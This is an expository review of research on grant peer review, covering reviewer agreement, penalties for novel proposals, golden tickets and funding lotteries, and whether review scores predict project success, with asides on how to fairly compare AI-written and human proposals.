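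For *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues filmed four mock NIH panels, in which 42 experienced reviewers assessed real cancer research applications, 25 in total, with the names changed. Most participants rated the meetings as very similar or identical to real ones. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for worse than chance. Within a panel, agreement was 0.09 among the assigned reviewers before the meeting and 0.67 among all members' final scores. Between panels, it fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

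Two panels reviewed an application given the pseudonym Molloy, and both began with a preliminary average of 3.0. One panel gave it a final score of 30. In the other, all three assigned reviewers announced a 4, and the chair remarked that the panel had raised "pretty serious concerns" for a score that good. All three then worsened their scores to 5, and the final score was 50. A second application, Abel, scored 20, 29 and 50 in three panels, while a fourth ranked it too low to discuss.

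Pier and colleagues found 71 moments in which panel members justified their scores or questioned someone else's. They think each panel worked out its own understanding of what a 3 or a 5 meant, so scores converged within panels but moved apart between them. Only 12 applications were discussed by two or more panels, too few to show how much discussion hurts. But the larger Finnish study also found no benefit from discussion, so agreement reached in a panel meeting is poor evidence that the panel has found the right answer.

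According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that panel discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. NIH may therefore have lost little reliability when it cut the share of applications that panels discuss. But some applicants may have lost the chance for a panel member to correct a plain error in a critique.

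### Do the proposals differ enough?

A few studies have found even less agreement. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, estimated the reliability of reviews of 25 NIH applications at zero. They concluded that an application's outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research, and others have cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

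Erosheva and colleagues object that NIH had funded all 25 applications, some of them at the second attempt, so the applications were all fairly strong. Reliability compares the differences between proposals with the differences between reviewers, so it drops when the proposals are alike, even if the reviewers are just as careful. If a researcher could obtain only proposals B and C from the earlier table, the estimated reliability would be zero because both average 4, even though their reviewers disagree as much as before.

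Erosheva and colleagues analyzed reviews of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and 72 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS). In both sets, the average of about three reviews had a reliability of around 0.6. When they kept only the top applications, reliability estimates of zero became likely. They also showed that an estimate of zero can appear by chance when each proposal has only a few reviews. Pier and colleagues had 83 ratings, and their margin of error was as large as 0.14.

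Erosheva and colleagues are right that zero inter-rater reliability among strong applications doesn't show that peer review is arbitrary. But a funder that can pay for 13% of its applications has to choose among the strong ones, where reviewers are least reliable. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the best. Some of that gap is due to chance, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same one. The gap still fits the idea that reviewers can recognize a bad proposal more easily than they can choose between two good ones.

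The same problem would affect a test of AI-written proposals. Fifty proposals from one system might be so similar in quality that good reviewers would look unreliable. Adding some deliberately bad proposals would raise the reviewers' measured reliability without making them better at picking the best. A fair comparison between two systems therefore needs to include how widely the proposals varied in quality.

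### Which criteria do reviewers agree on?

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 proposals for the R01, NIH's standard research grant. Each proposal received about 26 reviews. NIH had eventually funded all 48, but for half of them the scientists read an earlier version that NIH had turned down. For overall impact, the combined scores of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for a single review, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. These reliability estimates are probably too low for the full range of applications, for the reason Erosheva and colleagues give.

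Of the criteria, reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they can count someone's publications and past grants. They were particularly unreliable on significance and innovation, and it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on significance. An AI-written proposal has no investigator to assess, so its reviewers would lose the criterion they agree on most, while significance and innovation would matter just as much.

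Forscher and colleagues also counted the kinds of words that reviewers used, such as praise and criticism. Reviewers of the same proposal used different language, and each reviewer wrote in much the same way about different proposals. These counts would need at least 86 critiques per proposal to be even moderately reliable. Counting words ignores their context, so the critiques may agree more than the counts suggest. NIH hopes that its staff will rely more on critiques if it withholds the score, but this evidence suggests that the critiques are no more consistent than the scores.

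### Is disagreement useful?

Reviewers can also disagree for good reasons. If a psychiatrist, a microbiologist and a statistician read the antidepressant study, the statistician may be the only one to see that 400 patients are too few. Erosheva and colleagues note that program officers may deliberately seek different kinds of expertise, accepting less agreement in return for better decisions. In the Norwegian data, reviewers whom funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than others did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Specialists may know more of the points on which their field is divided.

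Reviewers also disagree about risk. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave experienced reviewers mock critiques with different levels of risk and found that the risks predicted the reviewers' scores better than the strengths did. Two reviewers may agree on what could go wrong but differ on how much it should count against the proposal.

But reviewers disagree even when they judge only one kind of merit. The journal *PLOS ONE* asks reviewers whether a finished paper is scientifically valid and tells them to ignore its novelty and importance. In reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts, Teplitskiy and colleagues still found a reliability of only 0.19. Reviewers also gave higher scores to authors who were closer to them in the co-author network, even when the link was too distant for favoritism to be a likely motive. Teplitskiy and colleagues think that scientists belong to schools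 of thought that differ on which methods and theories are sound. If so, three reviewers may represent only one or two schools, and an applicant's chances will depend on which ones.

The philosopher Carole Lee, Erosheva's co-author on the paper, accepts this danger but still defends disagreement. According to *peer review agreement*, Lee's view implies that reviewers should discuss their differences before anyone turns them into numbers, because early averaging discards their reasons. The mock panels suggest that discussion alone won't solve the problem, since each panel may reach a different answer. Funders could keep the individual scores and reasons alongside the average, so that a program officer can see whether an average of 4 means that everyone was lukewarm or that two people loved the proposal and one found a serious flaw.

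Some funders treat disagreement as a reason to fund a proposal, as ARPA-E's program directors did. Under a rule called a golden ticket, a single reviewer can advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one of its programs a golden ticket since 2017. The theory is that the lone supporter has noticed something valuable that the average score hides.

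Wang tested the theory on 10,625 papers rejected by a major machine learning conference, using later citations as the measure of success. One rule selected the papers with the best average scores, and another selected those with one reviewer much more enthusiastic than the rest, after adjusting for the average. When each rule selected a number equal to 10% of the year's accepted papers, the papers with the best averages ended up 7.75 percentile points higher in citations. The papers with a lone supporter did about as well as papers chosen by lottery.

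This suggests that an isolated high score is mostly noise, as expected if the reliability of a single review is around 0.2. But Wang could trace citations for only 70% of the rejected papers, and the conference reviewers were judging finished papers, while grant reviewers judge plans. A lone supporter of an untested plan might know something more valuable than a lone supporter of a finished paper. NSF's budget request for 2027 proposes trials of golden tickets, though Wang notes that the request includes no evaluation of the outcomes.

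## Do reviewers mark down novel proposals?

Golden tickets rest on the belief that panels undervalue unusual ideas. If they do, adding reviewers won't help, because averaging their scores doesn't remove a bias they share. A novelty penalty is a lower score that reviewers give a proposal because it is novel, when its quality is otherwise equal. It is hard to judge whether two proposals are otherwise equal, since the plans are untested. Most studies of grant competitions find that the most novel proposals and applicants do worse, while the largest study of journals finds the opposite.

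### Measuring novelty without asking reviewers

Reviewers' own novelty ratings are a poor way to test whether they penalize novelty, because someone who dislikes a proposal may rate it low on everything. Researchers therefore calculate novelty from the proposal itself. They usually assume that new work combines existing pieces of knowledge, and count a combination as novel if few or no people have tried it.

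One way to measure a proposal's novelty is to look for new combinations of keywords. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), a librarian labeled each proposal with terms from the list of 26,579 that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index medical papers. The team then checked every pair of terms against PubMed, the library's database, and calculated the share of pairs that no earlier paper had combined. A proposal with N terms has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 12 terms has 66. If six are new, the share is 9%.

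Another method uses the reference list. A paper that cites a psychiatry journal and a soil microbiology journal may be the first ever to cite the two together. Such a pair counts for more if the two journals usually appear in very different company. A gentler version of the method looks for rare pairs, not only new ones, and gives each pair a score:

z = (times papers cited the pair together − times expected by chance) / standard deviation of the chance figure

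If we expect papers to cite two journals together 200 times in a year by chance, with a standard deviation of 20, but they actually do so 100 times, the z-score is −5 and the pair is very unusual. Researchers measure a paper's novelty by its most unusual pairs and its conventionality by its typical ones. A paper can therefore be both novel and conventional if it adds a few surprising sources to a standard set.

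These measures are useful for comparing thousands of documents but unreliable for judging one, because they give a low score to a brilliant new question in familiar vocabulary and a high score to a senseless mixture of topics.

### An experiment with 142 reviewers

Boudreau and colleagues ran their experiment inside a real grant competition on endocrine disease at a US medical school. The first phase called for single-author proposals of about six pages that set out ideas and hypotheses. It attracted 150 proposals. The best 12 won $2,500 each, and their ideas shaped a second call with $1 million in seed grants. The school recruited 142 of its own researchers as reviewers, some with publications on endocrine disease and some with no connection to it. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. Reviewers didn't know who had written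 the proposals or who else was scoring them.

The team measured how close each reviewer was to each proposal by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones, on a ten-point scale where 10 was best. Because proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, closeness itself must have caused the gap. The team thinks that specialists notice more flaws. When the team ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest reviewers' scores, the average proposal moved about 32 places.

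The most novel proposals also scored lower. A straight-line fit puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel, but the relationship was not linear. Scores rose with novelty at first, and the drop came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Reviewers seem to have wanted some novelty but not a great deal.

The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. The team could only compare proposals that were similar in other respects, such as topic, length, number of references and the author's publication record. It had this information only for the 689 of 2,130 scores given to proposals from within the university. Adding more details about the authors' records barely changed the estimate, which makes a hidden difference between the authors less likely but doesn't rule one out.

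Both results affect comparisons between AI-written and human proposals. If specialists read the human proposals and generalists read the AI ones, the AI system could score up to a point higher because of the choice of reviewers alone. If experts see AI-written ideas as unusually novel, as they often do, any penalty for extreme novelty might lower the AI system's scores more.

### Criticism moves reviewers more than praise

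The reviewers in that experiment worked alone, but on most panels reviewers see each other's scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on how this affects reviewers, run in two medical research competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, each reviewer saw a range of scores that supposedly came from other experts, and could then change their own score. The researchers had made up the ranges so that they could randomly assign reviewers to see favorable or critical ones.

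Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, compared with reviewers who saw scores like their own. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. A small control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed their scores.

Part of this gap may come from the design, because reviewers who started near the top or bottom of the scale could see only one kind of disagreement. Among reviewers who started in the middle and could have seen either kind, the simplest comparison gives a cut of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56, which are nearly the same. The gap is larger, 0.91 against 0.51, in a comparison of the same reviewer's reactions to different proposals. Criticism probably counts for more, but how much more is uncertain.

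In the second competition, reviewers also explained their decisions. When reviewers had seen lower scores, 85% of their explanations discussed the proposal's merits and faults, compared with 74% when they had seen higher scores and 62% when they had seen similar ones. One reviewer lowered a score from 5 to 3 after seeing scores of 1–3, now objecting that the applicants hadn't controlled for a factor that affects gut bacteria. Reviewers who saw higher scores were more likely to write that they trusted their own judgment.

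Neither competition compared novel proposals with conventional ones. Lane and colleagues use "conservative" to mean preferring proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. This preference would probably hurt novel plans, which leave more questions open for critics to raise. It would matter most where panel members see one another's scores before voting, as at NIH. Wang's golden-ticket study cites earlier work in which panel discussion moved more applications below a likely funding line than above it.

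### The European Research Council

The European Research Council's founding mission statement encouraged "high risk/high gain" proposals, so its panels should be among the least likely to penalize novelty. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, tested whether they do, using 8,688 applications from 2007 to 2013. They couldn't read the proposals, so they looked at the applicants' papers from the previous five years. They counted an applicant as highly novel if at least one paper was among the 1% most novel in its field and year, as measured by new pairs of journals in its references. About 14% of applicants qualified.

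Overall, these applicants succeeded about as often as others. But they were also more likely to have a highly cited paper, which greatly improves an applicant's chances, so we have to separate the two effects. If an applicant with neither kind of paper has a 10% chance of a grant, the study's estimates imply the following chances for otherwise similar applicants.

| Papers in the previous five years | Chance of a grant |
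|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 7% |
| Highly cited only | 20% |
| Both | 15% |

Having published a highly novel paper therefore lowered the funding chances of both stars and other applicants. The penalty was clearest for researchers early in their careers. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), also reports a larger penalty for applicants outside the top institutions.

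Early-career applicants who reached the second stage and lost later produced fewer highly novel papers. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that novelty isn't rewarded. If so, panels influence what applicants propose next, and a funder that looked only at its current applications would underestimate how much its panels discourage novelty. Winning doesn't seem to make researchers much bolder either. Established researchers who won grants didn't increase their output of highly novel work relative to those who lost, and Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz, in *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, found that winners relied more on established knowledge than on unconventional ideas.

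The weakness of this evidence is that it measures the novelty of applicants' past papers rather than of their proposals. A researcher who has published novel papers may have submitted a dull proposal, and the panel may have been right to reject it. Still, results from elsewhere are similar. Veugelers and colleagues describe a Swiss program for breakthrough research in which scientists inclined toward novelty were more likely to apply but less likely to win. In a French program for new areas, such scientists were more likely to apply and no more likely to win. Among some 18,000 Australian proposals, those that drew on more distant fields were less likely to be funded.

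### Why journals favor novelty

Journals seem to treat novelty differently. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied more than 27,000 manuscripts sent to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 journals in the physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as more novel if it cited pairs of journals that are rarely cited together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and editors accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. This preference came largely from editors, while outside reviewers were mostly neutral about novelty. At *Cell*, among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, editors were 18 percentage points more likely to accept the most novel fifth.

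Conventionality helped even more, as editors across the journals accepted the most conventional fifth of manuscripts about 20 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth. The safest strategy was therefore to put a surprising element into a familiar setting. Reviewers did not disagree more about novel manuscripts than about others.

Missing data could exaggerate the preference for novelty. The researchers calculated novelty from published versions, so they had to leave out rejected manuscripts that they couldn't find in print elsewhere, including nearly half of those that *Cell* rejected. If novel manuscripts were less likely than others to be published after a rejection, the sample would leave out many rejections of novel work.

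Grant panels may penalize novelty even if journals favor it, because panels judge proposals without seeing the results. Teplitskiy and colleagues explain this with a model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which the same fair-minded reviewers can prefer safe proposals but surprising papers. A result is surprising only if people doubted it beforehand, and an applicant has no results to overcome that doubt.

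Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that gut bacteria explain why an antidepressant works, and an 80% chance that dosage does. A successful study of the bacteria would raise their belief in that explanation by 80 points, to 90%. A successful study of dosage would raise their belief in dosage by 15 points, to 95%. An editor who receives both finished papers will find the first far more interesting. But a panel has to allow for failure, so it expects 0.1 × 80 = 8 points from the bacteria study and 0.8 × 15 = 12 points from the dosage study. This example ignores what people learn from negative results, but it shows how a panel can favor the safer plan without prejudice against novelty.

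Authors also tend to write up the projects that worked, so many novel ideas that failed never reach an editor. A grant panel has to consider those ideas too.

### Dislike of risk, unfamiliarity or weaker ideas?

Reviewers may mark down novel proposals because they dislike risk. Gallo and Schmaling found that risks affect reviewers' scores more than strengths do. Novel research is risky, since highly novel papers are more likely than others to be among the least cited, as well as among the most cited. The larger penalty for early-career applicants also fits this explanation, since a long record makes a proposal seem less risky. But if reviewers disliked all uncertainty, those who knew least about a subject should have given the lowest scores in the medical school experiment, and they gave the highest. Any dislike of risk would have to be about ideas that nobody has tried, rather than gaps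 in the reviewer's own knowledge.

Unfamiliarity could work in a subtler way. Boudreau and colleagues argue that experts judge new ideas with mental models built on old ones and misread the parts that don't fit. This would affect specialists and outsiders alike, and the experiment did find that the penalty for novelty was about the same whether or not the reviewer worked in the area. If this explanation is right, choosing reviewers who know the area better would lower scores for all proposals without removing the penalty.

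Finally, very novel proposals may be weaker on average, since most untried combinations are untried for good reason. Boudreau and colleagues concede that they can't exclude this, but argue that if reviewers were judging correctly, scores would vary more for novel proposals, because the results of novel work vary more. That argument isn't convincing, because ten reviewers can agree that a project has a one-in-ten chance of a spectacular result and all give it the same middling score.

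The journal study found little sign that novel manuscripts were worse, but it covered only projects that had got far enough to produce a manuscript. Nothing so far shows how the novel proposals that panels rejected would have performed. Reviewers do score very novel proposals lower, but it is still unclear whether those scores are too low.

### Is feasibility the real obstacle?

A proposal for untried work rarely has pilot data or proven tools, so reviewers might mark it down on feasibility. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a researcher who wants to know how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no news organization ready to take part. A rival wants to study a similar system in English and already has data, measures and early results. A panel can reasonably call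 the English project more feasible. If panels keep doing so, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it lacks the earlier research that makes a project look feasible.

Trattner and LaRosa think AI will make this worse. Now that anyone can produce a polished application, panels may rely more on preliminary data and established partnerships, which partly reflect earlier grants. They cite a study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose review scores fell just above or just below a funding line. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below. Part of the gap arose because the researchers who missed out applied less often, and the study found no evidence that the winners' achievements with their first grant explained it.

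This is a good reason to think that feasibility scores reward readiness, but it doesn't show that they cause the novelty penalty. Boudreau and colleagues asked reviewers a single question, about a proposal's impact on "disease care, patients, or research," and the most novel proposals still scored lower. Some reviewers may have lowered the impact score of a plan they thought would fail. But a funder that dropped its feasibility criterion shouldn't expect the penalty to disappear.

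The European data give some support to the feasibility explanation. Among applicants without highly cited papers, the penalty for novelty was clear only at the second stage, when panels read the full plan. One panel member told an interviewer not to be fooled by the council's slogan, adding, "do not forget the feasibility aspects." But outside specialists also join the review at that stage, so their judgment may explain the penalty instead. Among highly cited applicants, the penalty was clear only at the first stage, when panels rely more on a short outline and a CV.

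A proposal's readiness is also separate from its novelty. The small-language project asks a fairly ordinary question but lacks data, while a startling hypothesis may need only a new analysis of existing records. An AI-written proposal could be at a disadvantage even if its idea is ordinary, because the system has no laboratory to collect pilot results in. A fair comparison would give the human and AI authors the same preliminary data or forbid both from using any.

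Trattner and LaRosa propose that funders offer small preparation grants and judge them by how much uncertainty they would resolve. In their example, a grant could pay for a dataset and a newsroom partnership, after which a panel could compare the two projects more fairly. These grants would help with questions that lack data, but not with ideas that reviewers misunderstand.

### What funders can do about it

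In the Austrian Science Fund's Emerging Fields program, a jury of 16 experts first reads three-page outlines, mainly to find original ideas. Outside reviewers then examine the full proposals, mainly for scientific quality. For *Inside the Funding Process*, Kolarz and Machado (2025) had GPT-4 estimate what share of each of 140 reviews dealt with each criterion, and checked a fifth of its answers by hand. Reviewers gave novelty significantly more space at the first stage and scientific quality significantly more at the second.

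Reviewers can evidently follow such instructions. It's less clear whether the program selects bolder work, since reviewers can write at length about novelty and still misjudge it, and a cautious second stage can reject bold proposals that passed the first. The program funded only five of 45 applications in its first round. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching reviewers about their limits, or giving them a calculated novelty measure beside the proposal. With that measure, a program officer could at least see when a low score went to an unusual idea.

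Golden tickets can help only if novel proposals divide reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) similarly argue against averaging because novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. But both Boudreau and colleagues and Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for extra disagreement about novel work and found none. If every reviewer takes a point off a novel proposal, there may be no one enthusiastic enough to use a ticket on it.

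Lone supporters are fairly common. Wang reports that 22% of 239 unfunded proposals to the Swiss National Science Foundation had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line. But such support may not predict success. Wang found that choosing rejected conference papers with a lone supporter worked no better than a lottery. Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The two groups' later citations were almost identical.

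Wang's alternative is to fund the runners-up, the rejected proposals with the best average scores. That is probably the better use of money if the aim is more citations, but it wouldn't correct for any novelty penalty, which would already be part of those averages. Wang also measured average citations, while golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs. And reviewers with only one ticket may use it for reasons their scores don't reflect. Villum Fonden could check this by following the projects its reviewers rescued.

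The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds researchers for seven years and puts less weight on preliminary data than the NIH does. Compared with similar scientists on NIH grants, its researchers had more great successes and more failures. Riskier work would probably produce this pattern, but the institute may also have picked bolder people.

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the agency picks at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council awards one of its grants this way, and its applicants favor random selection by about two to one. In other designs, the agency funds the very best proposals outright and draws lots only where the ranking is too uncertain to trust.

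Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and can afford 13. It funds the top five and picks eight more by lottery from the next 25, so each of those 25 has a 32% chance. A novel proposal that deserves 10th place but falls to 25th because reviewers penalize novelty would get nothing under a strict ranking, but has a 32% chance with the lottery. If the penalty pushes it down to 40th, it gets nothing either way. The lottery is worse for a conventional proposal that deserves 10th place and gets it, because its chance of a grant drops from 100% to 32%.

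A lottery would also help funders find out whether the penalty is a mistake. It would fund some novel and some conventional proposals with the same scores, and funders could compare their results. If reviewers had been marking novelty down unfairly, the novel projects should do better on average. If the two groups did equally well, the penalty was probably deserved.

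## Do review scores predict which projects succeed?

A low score for a novel proposal is fair only if the project was likely to do badly. Predictive validity is how well a score given before the work predicts its results. If panels' scores barely predict how projects proposed by humans turn out, they are weak grounds for judging AI-written proposals.

### What NIH scores predict

In the largest study, Li and Agha (2015) compared the review scores of more than 100,000 projects that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008 with the resulting papers and patents, as Clancy describes in *What does peer review know?* Projects had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents for each standard deviation (about ten percentile points) that their scores were worse, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025).

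Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions. The gap in citations between projects with better and worse review scores was about 20% before they adjusted for publication records, and most of it remained afterwards. This suggests that panels learned something from the applications that a CV wouldn't show.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data. They objected that Li and Agha had included many grants with scores too poor to be funded today, so they kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Grants in the best two percentiles received significantly more citations than the rest, but from the 3rd to the 20th percentile the score made little difference.

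They also split the grants into a more-cited and a less-cited half. In a random pair with one grant from each half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even among the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

The two studies are compatible, because a real difference in averages can be tiny compared with the differences between individual projects. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. If the expected total for a grant at the 5th percentile is 291 citations, a similar grant at the 15th would be expected to earn about 247. That gap of 44 citations adds up over thousands of grants, so a funder would be right to care about it, but it barely helps predict which of two grants will do better.

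Most other studies have found a weak link between review scores and later success, or none. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, reviewed 105 papers and concluded that peer review is at best a weak predictor of future performance, partly because reviewers disagree so much that their scores are noisy. One of their sources measured the commercial success of early-stage technologies in small businesses, instead of citations, and also found that reviewers' opinions predicted it only weakly. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, reached a similar conclusion and noted that the best rejected proposals do as well on citation measures as the accepted ones.

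### The projects nobody can see

Nearly all these studies share a flaw that makes panels look worse at predicting success than they are. Panels score every application, but funders pay for only the best-scored ones, so researchers can compare scores with grant results only within a narrow range of good scores. Scores differ little within that range, but luck still affects results just as much, so it accounts for a larger share of the differences in results.

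Suppose a panel scores ten proposals from 1 to 10, where 10 is best, and someone then carries out all ten and rates the results on the same scale.

| Proposal | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Result | 7 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Across all ten projects, the correlation between score and result is a strong 0.71. If the funder could afford only A to D, a researcher who saw only those four would find a correlation of 0.12 and conclude that the scores were close to worthless. But the panel would have chosen well, because the four funded projects have an average result of 7.5 and the other six would have averaged 3.8.

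*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) reports that scores on a test for would-be pilots had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training. Among the 13% of applicants with the best scores, the correlation fell to 0.18. Lindner and Nakamura worked at NIH's own review center, so they had an interest in defending its scores, but their argument is sound. They examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the funded applications scored at the 30th percentile or better.

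The few poorly scored projects that NIH funds are also unusual. Between the 35th and 40th percentiles, it funded about one in 32 applications, presumably those in which staff saw something special. Staff also negotiate changes before making an award, such as dropping a flawed experiment, and the score stays the same. Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH cut budgets and shortened projects more when the scores were worse. A project with a poor score may therefore succeed because staff fixed the problems the panel found, and in a simple correlation that success would make the panel look less accurate.

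A standard formula estimates how strong the correlation would be if the funder had paid for everything:

R = (r / u) / √(1 − r² + r² / u²)

Here r is the correlation among funded projects, and u is the standard deviation of their scores divided by the standard deviation of all scores. If scores follow a bell curve and the funder takes the top fifth, u is about 0.47. Scores that explain 1% of the variation in citations have a correlation of about 0.1 with them. The formula raises this to 0.21, which would still explain only about 4% of the variation. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship and can't correct for hand-picking and renegotiation. But it suggests that the absence of unfunded projects accounts for only part of the weak correlation.

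### Ways around the problem

Funders occasionally pay for projects they would normally reject. The 2009 US stimulus law gave NIH's heart, lung and blood institute extra money, and the institute funded 165 grants that had missed its usual cut-off, alongside 458 that had met it. Wang reports that the 165 earned about as many citations per million dollars as the others, after adjustment for field. The sample is too small to prove that the two groups were equally good, and staff may have picked the best of the applications below the cut-off. Still, the result fits what Fang and colleagues found.

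Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, 2024) tried to correct for selection statistically. They used 5,769 funded and rejected proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, with each reviewer's separate score. They first estimated each proposal's chance of funding, then allowed for that chance when they compared scores with results. The method needs a variable that affects whether a proposal is funded but not how good the research is, and they used the number of applications the reviewer had to score that month. This choice is reasonable, but a popular call might attract better or worse proposals as well as more of them, which would bias the correction.

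Overall, the scores again predicted results weakly or not at all. Scores did predict results when they came from specialists, the reviewers whose own papers were closest in content to the proposal. When a specialist put a proposal one fifth lower in the ranking, the project earned 63% fewer citations. Other reviewers' scores had no clear relationship with results.

Specialists' low scores were usually accurate, but their highest scores often went to projects that did much less well than they expected. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that specialists may overrate the importance of their own area or promote it deliberately. In the medical school experiment, however, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, so specialists' generosity may depend on the funder. The foundation also did not assign reviewers at random, and specialists may have received proposals that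 were easier to judge. A randomized trial registered in December 2025, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, should provide clearer evidence.

### The plan or the person?

A review score that predicts results may still not reflect the quality of the research plan. In an early-career competition for awards of €800,000, the Dutch Research Council gave a random half of its panelists each applicant's CV and full proposal, and gave the other half the CV and a one-paragraph summary. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* reports that withholding the full proposal had no detectable effect on how panelists ranked the proposals.

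If panelists rank people mainly by their CVs, their success in predicting results would not carry over to an AI-written plan with no CV. Li and Agha's result is evidence against this, since scores in their data still predicted citations among applicants with similar records. NIH applications are also more detailed than a paragraph, and an early-career award is partly a bet on the person. The Dutch panelists may also have learned all they needed about the idea from the summary. In that case, most of the work in a full proposal adds little to the judgment, and reviewers could judge AI-written ideas almost as well from a page.

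### What citations leave out

Nearly all these studies measure success by citations, which are easy to count and cover every field. But scientists often cite papers to support an argument, and Lindner and Nakamura point out that studies with striking positive results attract far more citations than equally relevant studies that found little. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong. A careful project showing that gut bacteria have no effect on antidepressants could save other laboratories years of work and still look like a failure because few papers cite it.

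Scientists also tend to cite established researchers because their names are familiar, and panels may favor the same people for the same reason. Scores and citations would then agree without either one measuring quality. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests this as one explanation for why panels seem able to pick out the top 2%. Scores and citations could also agree because reviewers and later authors are excited about the same topics.

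Li and Agha counted only papers published within five years of the award, so a project that needed eight years to produce results would have looked unsuccessful.

A project that fails may still have been the right one to fund. Suppose a safe study will certainly produce a result worth 6 points, and a long shot has a one-in-ten chance of a result worth 100. The long shot is worth 10 points on average, so the panel should prefer it, but nine times out of ten it will produce nothing and the panel will seem to have been wrong. Even ten such projects have a 35% chance of all failing. To tell whether a panel is good at choosing long shots, a researcher has to follow many of them and look at their average payoff. Likewise, we would learn little about an AI system's judgment by carrying out two or three of its plans.

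Results also depend on how a funder treats researchers after the award. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, who faced short review cycles and fixed deliverables and might lose their funding if a project failed. The study weighted the NIH group to resemble the institute's researchers, then compared how each group's output changed over time. The institute's researchers produced more high-impact papers and took their work in new directions.

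If even part of that gap comes from the terms of funding rather than the institute's choice of people, a score alone can't predict whether a plan will succeed. The same risky plan might fail under a three-year grant with fixed milestones and succeed under a seven-year one.

### Weak proposals and good ones

Conferences offer a better view of what happens to rejected work, because authors usually publish their rejected papers elsewhere. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) counted later citations for papers submitted to the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which they had chaired. They covered about 400 accepted papers and 680 rejected ones they could trace. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives the correlations between reviewers' quality scores and citations as 0.05 for accepted papers and 0.22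 for rejected ones.

Accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, so some of this difference is the shrinkage described above. Review scores also sorted the lower part of the field, as the rejected conference papers in Wang's study show. The rejected papers with the best average scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers chosen by lottery, and 10.7 points higher when only a tenth as many were chosen by score.

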